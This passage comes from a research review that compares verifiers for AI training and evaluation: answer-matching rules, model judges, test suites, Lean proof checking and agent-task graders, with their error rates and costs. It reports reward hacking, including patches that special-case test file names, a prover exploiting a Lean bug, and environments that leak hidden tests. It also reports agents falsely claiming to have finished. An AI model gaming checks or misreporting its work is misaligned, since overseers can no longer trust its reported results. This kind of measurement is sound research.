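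Other measurements are less favorable to models. Gupta and Joshi cite a test by Cai and colleagues on MATH-500 in which a language model accepted 33.6% of wrong answers and rejected 16.2% of correct ones. That gives a J of 0.50, compared with 0.90 for the rule check on the same benchmark, which accepted no wrong answers. In another study they review, the reward model AceMath-7B-RM was stricter, accepting only 2.0% of wrong answers but rejecting 39.2% of correct ones. A reward model returns a score, so the balance between the two errors depends partly on where the developer sets the cut-off. The wrong answers in that study were made by corrupting correct ones, and may be easier to spot than real mistakes.

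Many tasks have no answer key, so the verifier must judge solutions without one. *Variation in Verification* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) studied this case with 15 models, each of which solved problems and checked the other models' solutions. The researchers used the problems' known answers for scoring but hid them from the verifiers.

The share of wrong solutions that the verifier rejected depended heavily on the solver. Qwen2.5-72B rejected 68% of the wrong maths solutions by Llama-3.1-8B, but only 17% of those by the much stronger Qwen3-32B. With a 17% rejection rate, J cannot exceed 0.17, even if the verifier accepts every correct solution. Weaker models tend to contradict themselves or make other easily visible errors. Stronger models more often make one early mistake, such as missing a case, and then reason consistently from it. Rajput and colleagues saw the same trend with a different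 verifier.

Verifiers made the opposite error on difficult problems, rejecting correct solutions. Gupta and Joshi report that verifiers in this study rejected 0.6% of correct solutions on the easiest quarter of problems and 49.0% on the hardest. Zhou and colleagues noticed that a verifier often solves the problem itself and compares the results, so it rejects a correct solution when its own is wrong. They found such mistakes in 39.1% of the false negatives on hard problems. Even with more capable verifiers, balanced accuracy on hard maths problems (the average of the share of correct solutions accepted and the share of wrong solutions rejected) levelled off at around 65%, where guessing would give 50%.

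A verifier is also more likely to miss mistakes that resemble its own. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (Lu, Teehan and colleagues, 2025) tested 37 models on nine benchmarks and measured "verifier gain", the share of accepted answers that were correct minus the solver's accuracy without a verifier. Gains were largest when a model checked answers from a different model family, smaller within a family, and smallest when it checked its own answers. Verifiers accepted more wrong answers when their own solutions were more similar to the solver's.

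The stronger reasoning models gained almost nothing from checking themselves. Lu and colleagues suspect that these models already check their work while solving a problem. Phrases like "let me check" appeared in 96% of Qwen3's outputs, but in only 1–2% of outputs from the older Qwen2.5 and Llama 3. Verification helped more with Sudoku, logic problems and school maths, where checking an answer can be easier than finding one. It helped less with factual questions, where checking an answer requires knowing it anyway.

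If different families make different mistakes, a panel of judges from several families should do better still. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine judges from seven families on 1,000 pairs of sentences. The judges had to decide whether the first sentence implies the second, contradicts it or does neither, and the majority view of 100 people per item served as the correct answer. Kohli then used a formula from survey statistics to estimate how many independent judges the panel was worth:

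effective votes = k ÷ (1 + (k − 1) × c)

Here k is the number of judges and c is the average correlation between their errors. With nine judges and a correlation of 0.391, the result is 2.18. Adding more judges of the same kind would never raise it above 2.6.

The panel's majority vote was right on 72.0% of items, barely better than the best single judge at 71.8%. Independent judges with the same individual error patterns would have reached about 94%. Even when all nine judges agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time. On two similar datasets the best single judge beat the panel, and statistical methods that weight judges by reliability recovered at most 11% of the shortfall. People often disagree about sentence pairs like these, so judges' errors may be less correlated on maths answers, which are either right or wrong. But Kohli also found that the panel's votes were equivalent to about two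 independent votes on a test of chatbot responses, and Iyengar's eight judges shared many errors on maths problems.

A judge from another model family is still a better choice than the solver itself, even though nine such judges provide far fewer than nine independent opinions. All these studies used models from 2025 or earlier, so the exact rates are probably out of date. The effect of the verifier's strength relative to the solver's may well persist, because both have improved.

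### Test suites

The usual problem with test suites is coverage. Gupta and Joshi report that adding 80 times as many tests to HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, cut models' measured success rates by as much as 19–29%. On MBPP, a similar set, the original tests accepted 15.3% of the programs that a larger suite rejected. Inspection showed that only about half of those programs were wrong, so the larger suite had rejected some correct programs.

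In *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, Rajan (2026) looked for incorrect patches that pass the tests for 49 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a widely used set of real software bugs. Rajan gave Claude Sonnet 4 the bug report, the tests and part of the developers' fix, and asked for patches that pass the tests without solving the problem. A second model then wrote extra inputs for each task, and Rajan ran the passing patches and the developers' fix on these inputs to see whether their behavior differed.

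In 11 of the 49 tasks (22.4%), the tests accepted a patch that exploited them instead of properly solving the task. One such patch, for a Django bug, applied the required security settings only to the exact file names used in the test. Gupta and Joshi quote 28.5% from an earlier version of Rajan's work. Rajan lowered the figure after finding that the supposed exploits on three tasks were correct fixes.

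The rate depends heavily on the attacker. With the newer Claude Sonnet 5.5, it rose to 57.8% on the same tasks and tests, but it was 32.0% when the model did not see the developers' fix. The rate also depends on what counts as wrong, since some patches differ from the fix only in situations that the bug report doesn't cover. When only situations covered by the report were counted, the rates were 8.2% for the older model and 21.8% for the newer one. All 49 tasks come from two software projects, so the rates could be quite different for other projects.

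Deliberate attacks are a poor guide to how often ordinary wrong patches pass the tests. Rajan examined a public training set of 5,016 attempts at software tasks, all of which had passed their tests. Of 873 patches compared with the reference fix, 19.4% behaved differently in a case that the bug report describes. A model reviewed these and judged 6.9% of the 873 to be wrong, while most of the rest had harmless differences such as formatting. In two other training sets, the shares of wrong patches were 5.4% and 2.3%, and no person labeled the cases in any of the three sets.

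Estimates of the share of passing patches that are wrong are much further apart for DeepSWE, a newer coding benchmark. Rajan found that 542 of 1,344 passing patches (40%) differed from the reference on a stated requirement, but a strict review confirmed only 12 as wrong, or 0.9% of all passing patches. TestJack, a separate audit, rejected 43.5% of passing attempts. The two audits used different models and attempts, but much of the gap probably comes from how strictly each one defines a wrong patch. Rajan's 0.9% is a lower bound, and the true share could be much higher.

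Tests can also reject correct work. In February 2026, OpenAI published an audit of 138 hard tasks from SWE-bench Verified. Rajan reports that at least 59.4% of them had tests that reject correct solutions. This rate can't be applied to the whole benchmark, because tasks whose tests reject correct patches look hard and so are overrepresented in a sample of hard tasks.

Tests that a model writes to block wrong patches often reject correct ones too. When Rajan had a model write such tests, 65 of the 105 that gave a clear result failed on the developers' own fix. Some imported code from the wrong place, and one asserted the opposite of the documented behavior. Running each new test on the known fix catches such errors, but it doesn't show whether the test blocks wrong patches. A judge asked whether tests did so was right in only 31 of the 61 cases that running the tests could settle. The judge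 also reported that new tests had repaired seven tasks, but running the tests confirmed only one.

### Proofs and the statements they prove

The weak point in proof checking is the formal statement. Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman (2026), in *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking*, audited five collections of maths problems written for Lean, including several versions of the same collections. Their automatic tools raised 4,833 warnings across about 10,000 problems. In 398 cases, the tools produced a certificate of the fault, such as a counterexample to the statement. Neither number is an error rate, since the versions overlap and many warnings are harmless.

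Some faults come from Lean's conventions. Subtraction on natural numbers cannot go below zero, so 2 − 3 equals 0, and division by zero also gives 0. A formula that looks right can therefore mean something else in Lean. Other faults are translation errors. One problem requires a proof of an inequality and the cases in which the two sides are equal, but the formal version contains only the inequality. Another translation had contradictory conditions, from which any conclusion follows, so the theorem had a trivial proof. Half of the 398 certified faults came from one collection that declared statements as axioms, which allows a solver to "prove" a statement by citing it.

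These faults can lower or raise scores. If the formal statement is false, no valid proof exists and every attempt fails. Ammanamanchi and colleagues corrected 20 unprovable statements by hand. Two AI provers that had solved none of the originals solved three and two of the corrected versions, respectively. If the statement is weaker than the original problem, a prover gets credit for an easier result. Pass rates on one collection fell after its weakened statements were repaired. The two effects can partly cancel in an average score, so a plausible score does not show that the statements are sound.

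This also happens outside benchmarks. Ammanamanchi and colleagues describe how the AI system Aristotle solved a mistranslated version of a problem posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. This version was weaker than Erdős had intended, and nobody noticed the error until Aristotle found a trivial proof.

The software around the proof checker can also fail. In versions of Lean before 4.20.0, a bug let one command report success without a check by Lean's kernel, the small core program that verifies proofs. At least three proofs credited to DeepSeek-Prover-V2, a model trained by reinforcement learning, relied on this bug. Lean's developers fixed it, and the Lean community released a stricter tool for checking submitted proofs. But Rajan found a Lean task in a 2026 benchmark that accepted a proof after an attacker's code switched off part of the kernel's checking.

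No program can decide whether a formal statement matches what a person meant, so a human or a model has to judge. Ammanamanchi and colleagues tested models on 92 problems with known labels. GPT-5.2 caught 91% of the errors, but only 24% of its warnings were correct, so it is useful for little more than choosing what a person should read. Gupta and Joshi mention a system that translates answers into Lean and then tries to prove them. Its precision was 84.5%, even though the proof step rarely accepts anything false.

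### What decides the direction of error

These measurements fit Gupta and Joshi's conclusion that a verifier's family does not determine whether it tends to accept wrong outputs or reject correct ones. A useful predictor is how the verifier handles cases its designer did not foresee.

An answer-matching rule rejects any answer it cannot match, so it produces false negatives when correct answers take unforeseen forms. A test suite produces false positives instead, because it accepts any program that passes, including one with bugs the tests don't catch. Judges without an answer key seem to behave more like test suites, accepting a solution unless they detect an error, which would explain why they accept so many wrong solutions from strong models. A judge that solves the problem itself and compares results behaves more like an answer-matching rule, and it rejects correct work when its own solution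 is wrong.

Design choices can reverse these tendencies. The rule with a 0.01% tolerance accepts wrong answers because its designer allowed for rounding but forgot about large whole numbers. Tests written with one solution in mind can reject other valid ones, and a formal statement can be written too weakly or too strongly. Tightening a check often replaces one error with the other, as happened with the model-written tests. A developer who adds tests to keep out wrong patches should therefore also measure how many correct patches they reject.

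### Why a fixed sample cannot show resistance to gaming

Sample size is the first obstacle. If a verifier rejects all n wrong outputs in a random sample, its true false-positive rate could still be as high as about 3/n (the upper end of a 95% confidence interval). Very hard tasks can require a false-positive rate of about 0.05%, and confirming that rate takes around 6,000 wrong outputs with no false positives. The test by Huang and colleagues contained 8,000 responses, many of them correct.

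A larger sample could reveal a weakness in a verifier but still couldn't rule one out, because the outputs come from models that nobody has trained against that verifier. On the same tests, Rajan found that the share of tasks with an accepted wrong patch was 22.4% with one attacker and 57.8% with another. A policy in training is also a kind of attacker, and it makes far more attempts. In later training runs, Huang and colleagues found that some of the verifiers with better scores on the fixed sample were easier to game.

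Some weaknesses are not visible in finished outputs. *Avalon-M1* (2026) describes a large reinforcement-learning run whose developers audited their training environments beforehand but still had to merge 305 fixes across 114 environment repositories during the run. One environment included the names of hidden tests in its feedback, and another left the correct fix in the project's version history, where the policy could look it up. A patch copied from that history is correct, so any accuracy test would count the verifier's acceptance of it as a success. Some of the 305 fixes repaired broken environments rather than closing loopholes.

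Watching the training run does not solve this either if the only information comes from the verifier, because accepted wrong answers earn the same reward as accepted correct ones. Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026) prove in *Verifier Errors in RLVR* that this information is, in general, not enough to detect accepted errors, or to guarantee fewer of them without losing correct answers. They propose auditing some of the current policy's answers by independent means during training and using the results to correct the reward. In their experiments, these partial audits reduced accepted errors and increased the number of correct answers.

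## Accuracy tests on long agent tasks

An agent working in a browser, an office suite or a codebase may take dozens of steps, and it rarely produces a single answer that a rule could check against an answer key. So the verifier has to examine the result of the agent's work, and often the steps the agent took.

### Why simple comparisons fail

*Evidence-First Agentic Verification* (Sanayei, Dumitru et al., 2026) describes a simulated personal assistant whose user asks it to track February spending and update a report on saving for a house. After 51 recorded events, the assistant replies only that it has updated the report. The saved report puts the month's Amazon spending at $1,147, but the account data the assistant retrieved shows $1,832.48. A verifier that relied on the reply would accept the wrong total.

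Checks that compare a run with one reference solution tend to reject correct runs, because many tasks allow several routes and end states. *VerifierBench* (Yin, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a customer-service task at a bank in which a checking program written by a model rejected all nine correct solutions. They included a harmless query about the customer's past disputes, which was missing from the program's list of permitted operations.

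An agent can also do more than the user asked. *VeriCUA* (Sun, Yu and colleagues, 2026) reports a case in which the user wanted one video and the agent recorded three clips, yet two simpler verifiers passed the attempt. The training pipeline in *Fara-1.5* (2026) checks separately for correctness, efficiency and whether the agent consulted the user at "critical points", and it discards attempts that went ahead without approval. *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (2026) recommends scoring the process and the outcome separately, since an agent may do everything right and still fail, for example because a product has sold out.

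### Four designs

Researchers often break such a task into a rubric, a list of yes-or-no criteria. The savings task has 30 criteria, including that the stored savings goal is $20,000, that the saved Amazon total matches the account data, and that the agent consulted the Chase bank account before reporting the total.

The simplest design is a response-only judge, a language model that receives the request, a criterion and the agent's final message, and decides whether the agent met the criterion. Sanayei and colleagues ran a judge called Autorubric this way. In the savings task, the judge has almost no evidence because the final message contains no figures.

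A snapshot judge compares the environment before and after the attempt. A system called Archipelago records the files at both points, identifies what changed, extracts the contents of the changed documents and gives all this to a model with one criterion at a time. The model's input includes the $1,147 in the saved report but not what the agent read along the way, because reading data doesn't change the environment.

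Other verifiers go looking for evidence. Sauron, built by Sanayei and colleagues at the data company Scale AI, keeps the action log and the final state outside the model's context and works as follows:

1. A small model groups criteria that probably depend on the same evidence.
2. For each group, an investigating model searches the log and the state, then opens the relevant items.
3. The investigator submits claims, each with a pointer to its source.
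4. Ordinary code compares exact values with the source. A separate model checks claims that need interpretation, seeing only the claim and the cited passage.
5. A verdict stands only if verified claims support it.

In the savings task, Sauron finds both Amazon totals and marks the criterion unmet. *Verifying Agents in Rubric-Graded Environments* (Dücker, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) describes Gandalf, a verifier with more freedom. Gandalf has a terminal and a file editor, works on a copy of the agent's files inside the agent's own environment, and chooses what to open. It does not read the action log by default.

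The last design is a reusable checking program. A model reads the task and the service's documentation, then writes code that inspects the state before and after an attempt and returns a verdict. The developer freezes the code and runs it on every later attempt without calling a model again.

The reusable program counts as an environment check, although a model wrote it, and the other three designs are model-based.

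### Accuracy and cost on rubrics

Sanayei and colleagues compared five verifiers on 100 personal-assistant episodes. People had labeled 2,586 criteria for these episodes, and the agent had failed about 30% of the criteria. The main score is F1 for finding failures, which balances precision (the share of criteria marked unmet that really are unmet) and recall (the share of unmet criteria that the verifier catches). The table gives the results with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol as the underlying model.

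| Verifier | Evidence available | F1 | Cost of the full run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sauron | Final state and action log | 0.96 | $298 |
| Gandalf | Final state | 0.92 | $388 |
| Archipelago | Changes between snapshots | 0.92 | $2,058 |
| Autorubric | Final response | 0.65 | $76 |
| Agent-as-a-Judge | Final state and action log | 0.52 | $235 |

Sauron scored 0.04 higher than Gandalf and cost 23% less. Archipelago also scored 0.04 lower than Sauron and cost 6.9 times as much. Autorubric was the cheapest but never scored above 0.70 with any of the eight underlying models. Agent-as-a-Judge, an older system, could inspect the same sources as Sauron but did little better than the score of about 0.46 it would get by marking every criterion unmet, so access to evidence was not enough by itself for accurate grading.

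Sauron's precision and recall imply that it passed about 3% of unmet criteria and failed about 3% of met ones, for a J of roughly 0.94. Gandalf's J is about 0.90. These figures are per criterion. Sauron disagreed with the human labels 65 times across the 100 episodes, so a reward that required every criterion to pass would be less reliable than the per-criterion figures suggest. Of the 65 disagreements, 48 arose because Sauron interpreted the criterion more strictly than the human labelers did.

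The same team tested whether verifiers detect misleading runs. It built 637 pairs, each containing a clean run and a version with a planted fault, such as a fabricated claim or a write that silently failed. Sauron flagged 97% of the faulty versions and 2% of the clean ones. Autorubric, given only the response, flagged 51% of the faulty versions and 68% of the clean ones, which is worse than guessing. Given the full log, it flagged 84% of the faulty versions and 13% of the clean ones. Many of the faults were visible only in the log, so the test favors verifiers designed to read it.

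Sauron is not always cheaper than Gandalf. On TRAIL, a benchmark in which verifiers look for errors anywhere in a recorded log, Sauron was more accurate but cost $841, compared with $441 for Gandalf. Targeted searches save less money when the verifier must rule out an error across the whole log.

Gandalf's developers at Handshake AI compared it with Archipelago on 2,464 criteria from 24 investment-banking tasks, with one attempt per task. Two bankers judged every criterion, agreeing on 92.1%, and a senior reviewer settled the final labels. With Google's Gemini 3 Flash, Gandalf scored an F1 of 0.864 for $9.81, and Archipelago scored 0.852 for $46.73. The gap was wider with GPT-5.4, where Gandalf scored 0.892 for $49.46 and Archipelago scored 0.765 for $144.64.

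In this evaluation AutoRubric received the agent's whole trajectory and performed much better. On a second set of 396 criteria from personal-productivity tasks, it scored 0.934 for $1.43, close to Gandalf's 0.955 for $7.68. But AutoRubric sends the trajectory again for every criterion, and with GPT-5.4 a single banking task cost $189, so Dücker and colleagues stopped that test. Grading several criteria together avoids much of this repetition. When Gandalf graded 16 criteria per session instead of 64, its F1 rose from 0.858 to 0.880, but the cost rose from about $10 to $26. Groups smaller than 16 cost still more without improving accuracy.

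Neither comparison is independent, because each team tested its own design and chose the settings for its rivals. Gandalf's evaluation did not include Sauron, so only Sauron's developers have compared the two. The F1 scores also can't be compared between datasets, because marking everything unmet would score 0.50 on the banking tasks and 0.75 on the productivity tasks, where failures were more common. Still, both teams found that a verifier that looks for its own evidence can match or beat a snapshot judge for less money.

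### Abstention

Sauron must judge every criterion, and it marks a criterion unmet if it cannot find enough evidence. VeriCUA, from Google and the University of Hong Kong, can instead withhold a verdict. It inspects the application before writing its rubric, then chooses between looking at the screen and querying files or databases. Each finding must cite a read that actually took place. VeriCUA can use the agent's claim that it has finished as a hint about where to look, but not as proof of success.

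When VeriCUA can access the machine after the attempt, it needs one suitable read of saved data to confirm a requirement and two separate checks to refute one. It abstains if any mandatory requirement is unresolved and none has been refuted. Sun and colleagues compared VeriCUA with a script that a model writes for each task without first inspecting the application. They used benchmarks for phone apps (AndroidWorld), desktop software (OSWorld) and scientific software (ScienceBoard), and treated each benchmark's official evaluator as correct.

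| Benchmark | False-positive rate, script | False-positive rate, VeriCUA | Attempts VeriCUA decided | Accuracy when it decided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AndroidWorld | 16.9% | 7.7% | 82% | 95.1% |
| OSWorld | 25.9% | 13.9% | 78% | 88.7% |
| ScienceBoard | 21.7% | 5.4% | 70% | 91.6% |

VeriCUA also rejected about 80% of the agents' false reports of completion. Its advantage is smaller if a training loop treats every abstention as a failure, because correct attempts that VeriCUA could not confirm become false negatives. Its J on OSWorld is then 0.57, compared with 0.52 for the script. But its low false-positive rate matters on hard tasks. On ScienceBoard, where the agent succeeded on only 24% of tasks, 77% of the attempts VeriCUA accepted were correct, compared with 51% for the script.

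A developer could instead drop undecided attempts from training. This avoids punishing correct work, but the policy gets no feedback on tasks whose results are hard to observe. Better access to evidence leaves fewer attempts undecided. On AndroidWorld, VeriCUA decided 45% of attempts when it could only use the screen and 82% when it could also run queries, with no additional false positives.

Sun and colleagues attribute about 18 of VeriCUA's 28 false positives on OSWorld to errors in the official evaluators, which had marked successful attempts as failures. Correcting those labels would lower VeriCUA's false-positive rate from 14% to between 5% and 6%. The other verifiers' rates might fall too, since some of their false positives may have the same cause.

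VeriCUA makes tens of tool and model calls per trajectory. In one AndroidWorld test, it used about 39,000 tokens and 97 seconds per attempt, compared with 16,000 tokens and 60 seconds for the script. On one set of recorded trajectories, it used around ten times as many tokens as three simpler judges combined.

### Checking programs written once

A reusable program avoids most of the repeated cost, but models often write programs that are too strict. Yin and colleagues had 19 models write checking programs for 222 tasks, then ran the programs on 4,993 hidden solutions that included valid alternatives and deliberate attacks. Depending on the model, the programs rejected 79% to 96% of invalid solutions but accepted only 21% to 70% of valid ones. The study's main score, which is equivalent to J, ranged from 0.11 to 0.62, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored highest.

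In the detailed records for nine models, at least 88% of the wrong rejections came from programs that rejected every solution to their task. Such a program has no false positives, but its J on that task is zero and it gives GRPO no training signal. The models often tested their own programs, but either the sample solutions shared the program's mistaken assumptions or the model never confirmed that a correct solution passed. Yin and colleagues recommend running each program on a correct solution and on other solutions that the task permits.

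*AgentProofBench* (Ning, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared two ways of checking tasks in four web services, including Slack and the project-management tool Linear. One used reusable programs, and the other used a model that judged each result afresh, spending up to twelve turns inspecting the service. In tests on collections of items, the programs accepted 3.5% of faulty results and the model accepted 31.7%. But the programs accepted only 77.8% of correct results, compared with 98.6% for the model. On the ordinary results of agents' work, the model did better, with a balanced accuracy of 99.0% compared with 92.1% for the programs.

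The median check took 0.58 seconds with a program and 20.69 seconds with a fresh judgement. A program typically saved enough in model fees to cover the fees for writing it after about ten to twelve uses, so even one group of 16 rollouts could justify writing one. Under the earlier rule for staged checks, a developer would often send work that the program rejected to the fresh judge. That would recover correct work, but it could also let through some of the planted faults that the program had caught.

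Reuse is also risky because the same instruction can require different work when the starting data changes. One task mentioned a user called Elena, and two programs had stored her internal identifier. When the name later referred to someone else, both programs rejected every correct result. However, of the 172 programs that passed every test on the original data, 163 still passed every test after a relevant change.

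A wrong rejection can also lead an agent to undo correct work. In one case, an agent had assigned tasks to the right team, but the program checked for the team in the original data. The agent was told only that its work had not passed, so it moved two items to the old team, and the program accepted the result.

Ning and colleagues measured this effect by restarting agents from 44 half-finished attempts. Agents delivered correct work in 33 cases with a program deciding when to stop, in 41 with a fresh judge, and in 42 with a plain request to finish the task and preserve completed work. The verifiers gave no details of what was wrong, and more specific feedback might have helped.

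### Checking selected steps

A verifier can also intervene before an agent makes a mistake. In *SWE-Verifier*, Zou, Chennareddy and colleagues (2026) trained a model with 4 billion parameters to score a coding agent's proposed action. The agent goes ahead if the score is high; otherwise it proposes alternatives and the small model picks one. The researchers tested this on the 500 software bugs in SWE-bench Verified, with two models as the agent. Costs in the table are relative to the same agent without a verifier.

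| Strategy | MiniMax-M2.7: tasks solved | Cost | DeepSeek-V4-Flash: tasks solved | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No verifier | 75.47% | 1.00× | 72.60% | 1.00× |
| Agent's model picks from three full attempts | 75.85% | 3.50× | 74.30% | 4.19× |
| Agent's model checks every step | 75.27% | 3.35× | 72.67% | 3.99× |
| Untrained small model checks every step | 76.40% | 2.26× | 72.53% | 2.03× |
| SWE-Verifier checks selected steps | 77.20% | 1.09× | 74.27% | 1.13× |

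SWE-Verifier checked fewer than 4% of steps. With MiniMax-M2.7, it solved about nine more tasks out of 500, a gain of about 1.8 percentage points, while the reported spread between runs was around one percentage point. Its saving over the other verification strategies is therefore much clearer than its improvement in success. However, the cost figures leave out the small model's computation.

More checking sometimes made the agent worse. On a subset of 202 tasks, the agent scored 72.3% when one version of the trained verifier intervened on 0.5% of steps, but only 67.2% when it intervened on all of them, compared with 68.5% without the verifier. Zou and colleagues suggest that the small model had learned from clearly different actions and could not rank the nearly identical ones that a single agent proposes. The choice of steps also mattered. In a preliminary test, the agent solved 76.6% of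 tasks with checks only in the final phase of each attempt, and 75.0% with checks on every fifth step.

### Does a more accurate verifier train a better agent?

Most of this evidence measures agreement with labels, and few of the studies train an agent with the verifier. Sanayei and colleagues leave that test to future work and warn that text an agent writes to sway the verifier could still mislead Sauron. Dücker and colleagues did not test whether Gandalf's accuracy leads to better agents either. In robotics, too, *No Free Checker* finds that researchers rarely report both agreement and the resulting improvement for the same verifier. Some work on software-repair agents does train with competing verifiers.

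One exception for computer use is a separate system also called *VeriCUA* (Wang, Lu and colleagues, 2026). The researchers trained a small judge to decide what to inspect and when to stop, while a second, fixed model operated the software. Training raised a 4-billion-parameter judge's agreement with official outcomes from 69.6% to 74.1%, averaged over three benchmarks. GPT-5.4, prompted with examples, reached 68.7%. The researchers then trained the same agent with rewards from different verifiers. The trained judge raised the share of tasks solved within four attempts by 3.21 percentage points, or about nine tasks out of 280.

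In *Verify by Doing* (Lin, Chen and colleagues, 2026), an agent and its evaluator both revise their instructions during a task, without changing a model's weights. The evaluator uses tools to inspect the results. The system solved 37.0% of 600 workflow tasks, compared with 34.3% when the evaluator could only read existing records and 35.4% when its procedures stayed fixed. When choosing among the same six outputs per task, the updated evaluator achieved a pass rate 4.6 points higher than the original evaluator. A different search method that could see the benchmark's real scores solved 42.6%, so inaccurate feedback may still have limited the system.

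## Measured costs of each kind of check

Checking an attempt can take anything from a millisecond of arithmetic to several dollars in model fees, and on long tasks producing the attempt often costs more than checking it. Researchers rarely time different checks on the same task and hardware, so most published figures give a rough idea of how much time or money a check takes, but not which check takes the least.

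### The price of a verdict

Comparing an answer with a key takes almost no time. In *Probing Structural Mathematical Reasoning in Language Models with Algebraic Trapdoors* (2026), a checker that used only integer arithmetic took at most a millisecond per problem, while the models' attempts lasted between 30 seconds and two and a half hours. The longest attempt cost about $5 and failed. Symbolic mathematics takes longer to check. In *Counterexample Generation via Per-Theorem Symbolic Verifiers* (2026), the program that tested each proposed counterexample took a median of 0.13 seconds and at most 0.33 seconds. Some symbolic comparisons hang, so Xin ran each maths check in its own process with a five-second limit.

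Running even a short program costs much more. *Adaptive Generate-Rank-Verify* (2026) estimates that testing 42,496 programs took 250 to 400 hours of processor time. An 8-billion-parameter reward model scored the same programs in 2 to 3 hours on one GPU, the type of chip that runs most language models. A GPU-hour is more expensive than an hour on an ordinary processor core, but by these estimates it would have to cost over 80 times as much for the tests to be cheaper. Programs stuck in a loop add to the cost of testing because they run until the time limit. *Exploring Pass-Rate Reward in Reinforcement Learning for Code Generation* (2026) sets the limit at three times the reference solution's running time, with a minimum of 10 seconds and a maximum of 30.

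Lean takes about a second to check a typical competition proof if its large mathematics library is already in memory. In *AXLE*, Xin, Schneidman and colleagues (2026) timed 5,000 such proofs on a rented Amazon server with eight virtual processors. The median wait was 1.05 seconds with their service, which belongs to Axiom Math and keeps the library in memory, and 5.14 seconds when Lean started afresh for each proof.

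Stricter proof checking can take far longer. AXLE's strict mode confirms that a proof matches the original statement, but it assumes that Lean's kernel has checked everything already in memory. Two other tools re-check that material, with median times of 10 and 96 seconds, compared with about one second for AXLE. AXLE and the slower tool agreed on all 938 requests for which both gave a verdict, so the extra time protects mainly against proofs written to fool the checker. A policy in training could learn to write such proofs, as the DeepSeek prover's reliance on a Lean bug suggests. Only 58 of the 938 proofs passed, so running the slower tool only on proofs that AXLE accepts would avoid about 94% of its runs.

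The compute needed also depends heavily on the proofs. In *Learning Lean Feedback for Efficient Proof-Candidate Evaluation on GPUs*, Milikic, Bamas and colleagues (2026) used about 77 core-seconds per proof to check the output of three AI provers on a 64-core server. On 10,000 other proofs and a similar machine, their pipeline was almost seven times as fast. *Isabelle Pool Server* (2026) measures a different proof assistant, counts short chunks instead of whole proofs, and warns against ranking its speed against Lean's. Its 32 workers checked 53 chunks per second, but only 15 per second when the time to start each session was included.

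Milikic and colleagues also trained models to predict whether Lean would accept a proof. The fastest took 0.004 seconds per proof on one GPU, but at its default cut-off it was right on only 58.6% of proofs, slightly below the 59.2% that rejecting every proof would have scored. A two-stage predictor took 0.29 seconds and was right on 87.8%.

The cost of using a model as a judge depends on the model and on how much it writes. In September 2026, *JEV-as-a-Judge* (2026) compared short judgments by JEV, a small specialised model, with those of GPT-6 Astra. JEV cost 1/277 as much and scored 1.7 percentage points lower. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that three language models cost between 29 and 325 times as much as a small model when judging with rubrics. In *xVerify* (2025), judging 800 answers with GPT-4o cost $1.48 without written reasoning and $2.45 with it.

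*Pessimistic Verification for Open Ended Math Questions* (2025) tests a method that rejects a mathematical proof if any of several passes by a judge model finds an error. With GPT-5 mini, increasing the number of passes from one to twelve raised the balanced F1 score from 0.78 to 0.87 and multiplied the cost by about twelve. A staged version scored 0.85 at one-fifth of the twelve-pass cost.

The table lists the cost of one verdict in several of these tests. The tasks and hardware differ, so the rows should not be read as a ranking.

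| Check | Source | Hardware or model, date | Wait | Processor time or fee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unit tests, short program | *Adaptive Generate-Rank-Verify* | 64 CPU workers, May 2026 | – | 20–30 CPU-seconds |
| Reward model, same programs | *Adaptive Generate-Rank-Verify* | One L40S GPU, May 2026 | – | About 0.2 GPU-seconds |
| Lean, competition proofs | Xin and colleagues | 8 virtual processors, June 2026 | 1.05 s | 3.8 processor-seconds |
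| Lean, output of three provers | Milikic and colleagues | 64 CPU cores, October 2026 | – | 77 core-seconds |
| Two-stage prediction of Lean's verdict | Milikic and colleagues | One H100 GPU, October 2026 | – | 0.29 GPU-seconds |
| Short judgment, small model | *JEV-as-a-Judge* | JEV, September 2026 | 0.15 s | $0.00004 |
| Short judgment, large model | *JEV-as-a-Judge* | GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | 1.89 s | $0.012 |
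| Reasoning judge, one pass | *Pessimistic Verification for Open Ended Math Questions* | GPT-5 mini, November 2025 | 6 s | $0.006 |
| Reasoning judge, twelve passes | *Pessimistic Verification for Open Ended Math Questions* | GPT-5 mini, November 2025 | 79 s | $0.071 |

A judge that inspects a whole agent rollout costs more than any of the judges in the table. In the personal-assistant test, Sauron cost about $3 per rollout and Archipelago about $21. Judges also differ in response time, from about 1.5 seconds for the fastest to about 90 seconds for the slowest in *LLM-as-a-Judge for Contest-Style Human-AI Co-Creation* (2026).

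*HALLMARK* (2026) is unusual in reporting the costs of both rule-based and model-based checks on the same task, verifying that citations are genuine. Rule-based tools cost a fraction of a cent per citation, while a single model call cost cents. Giving the model lookup tools multiplied its cost by two to five without a matching gain in accuracy.

### The attempt before the verdict

Comparisons of verifiers often combine the resources used for the verdict with those used for the rollout before it. An agent that repairs software usually needs a working environment while it edits and runs code, whatever checks the result. Replacing the final tests with a judge saves only the resources those tests use. In *SWE-MiniSandbox*, Yuan, Wu and colleagues (2026) timed a conventional setup in which a rollout took 367 seconds and the final tests took 15. In *Dockerless*, rollouts averaged 2,308 seconds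 and verdicts took between 41 and 180 seconds.

A developer can do without an environment only if neither the policy nor the check needs one. Wei and colleagues' policy wrote patches without running any code, and their rule scored the patches by similarity, so neither step needed an environment.

*OSWorld-Pro* (2026) reports that running one model through a benchmark of more than 300 desktop computer-use tasks can cost thousands of dollars, or several dollars per attempt. On tasks like these, halving the price of a short judge call would barely change the total cost.

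Checking takes up a larger share of the total time when attempts are short and checks are slow. Milikic and colleagues trained a prover that wrote 1,024 proofs per training step. Checking them with 64 Lean workers took about 420 of the step's 1,050 seconds. When the researchers instead stopped Lean after about 90 seconds and used predicted verdicts for the proofs it had not finished checking, the step took about 720 seconds. The final prover solved almost the same share of problems on its first attempt (62.2%, compared with 62.4% with full checking).

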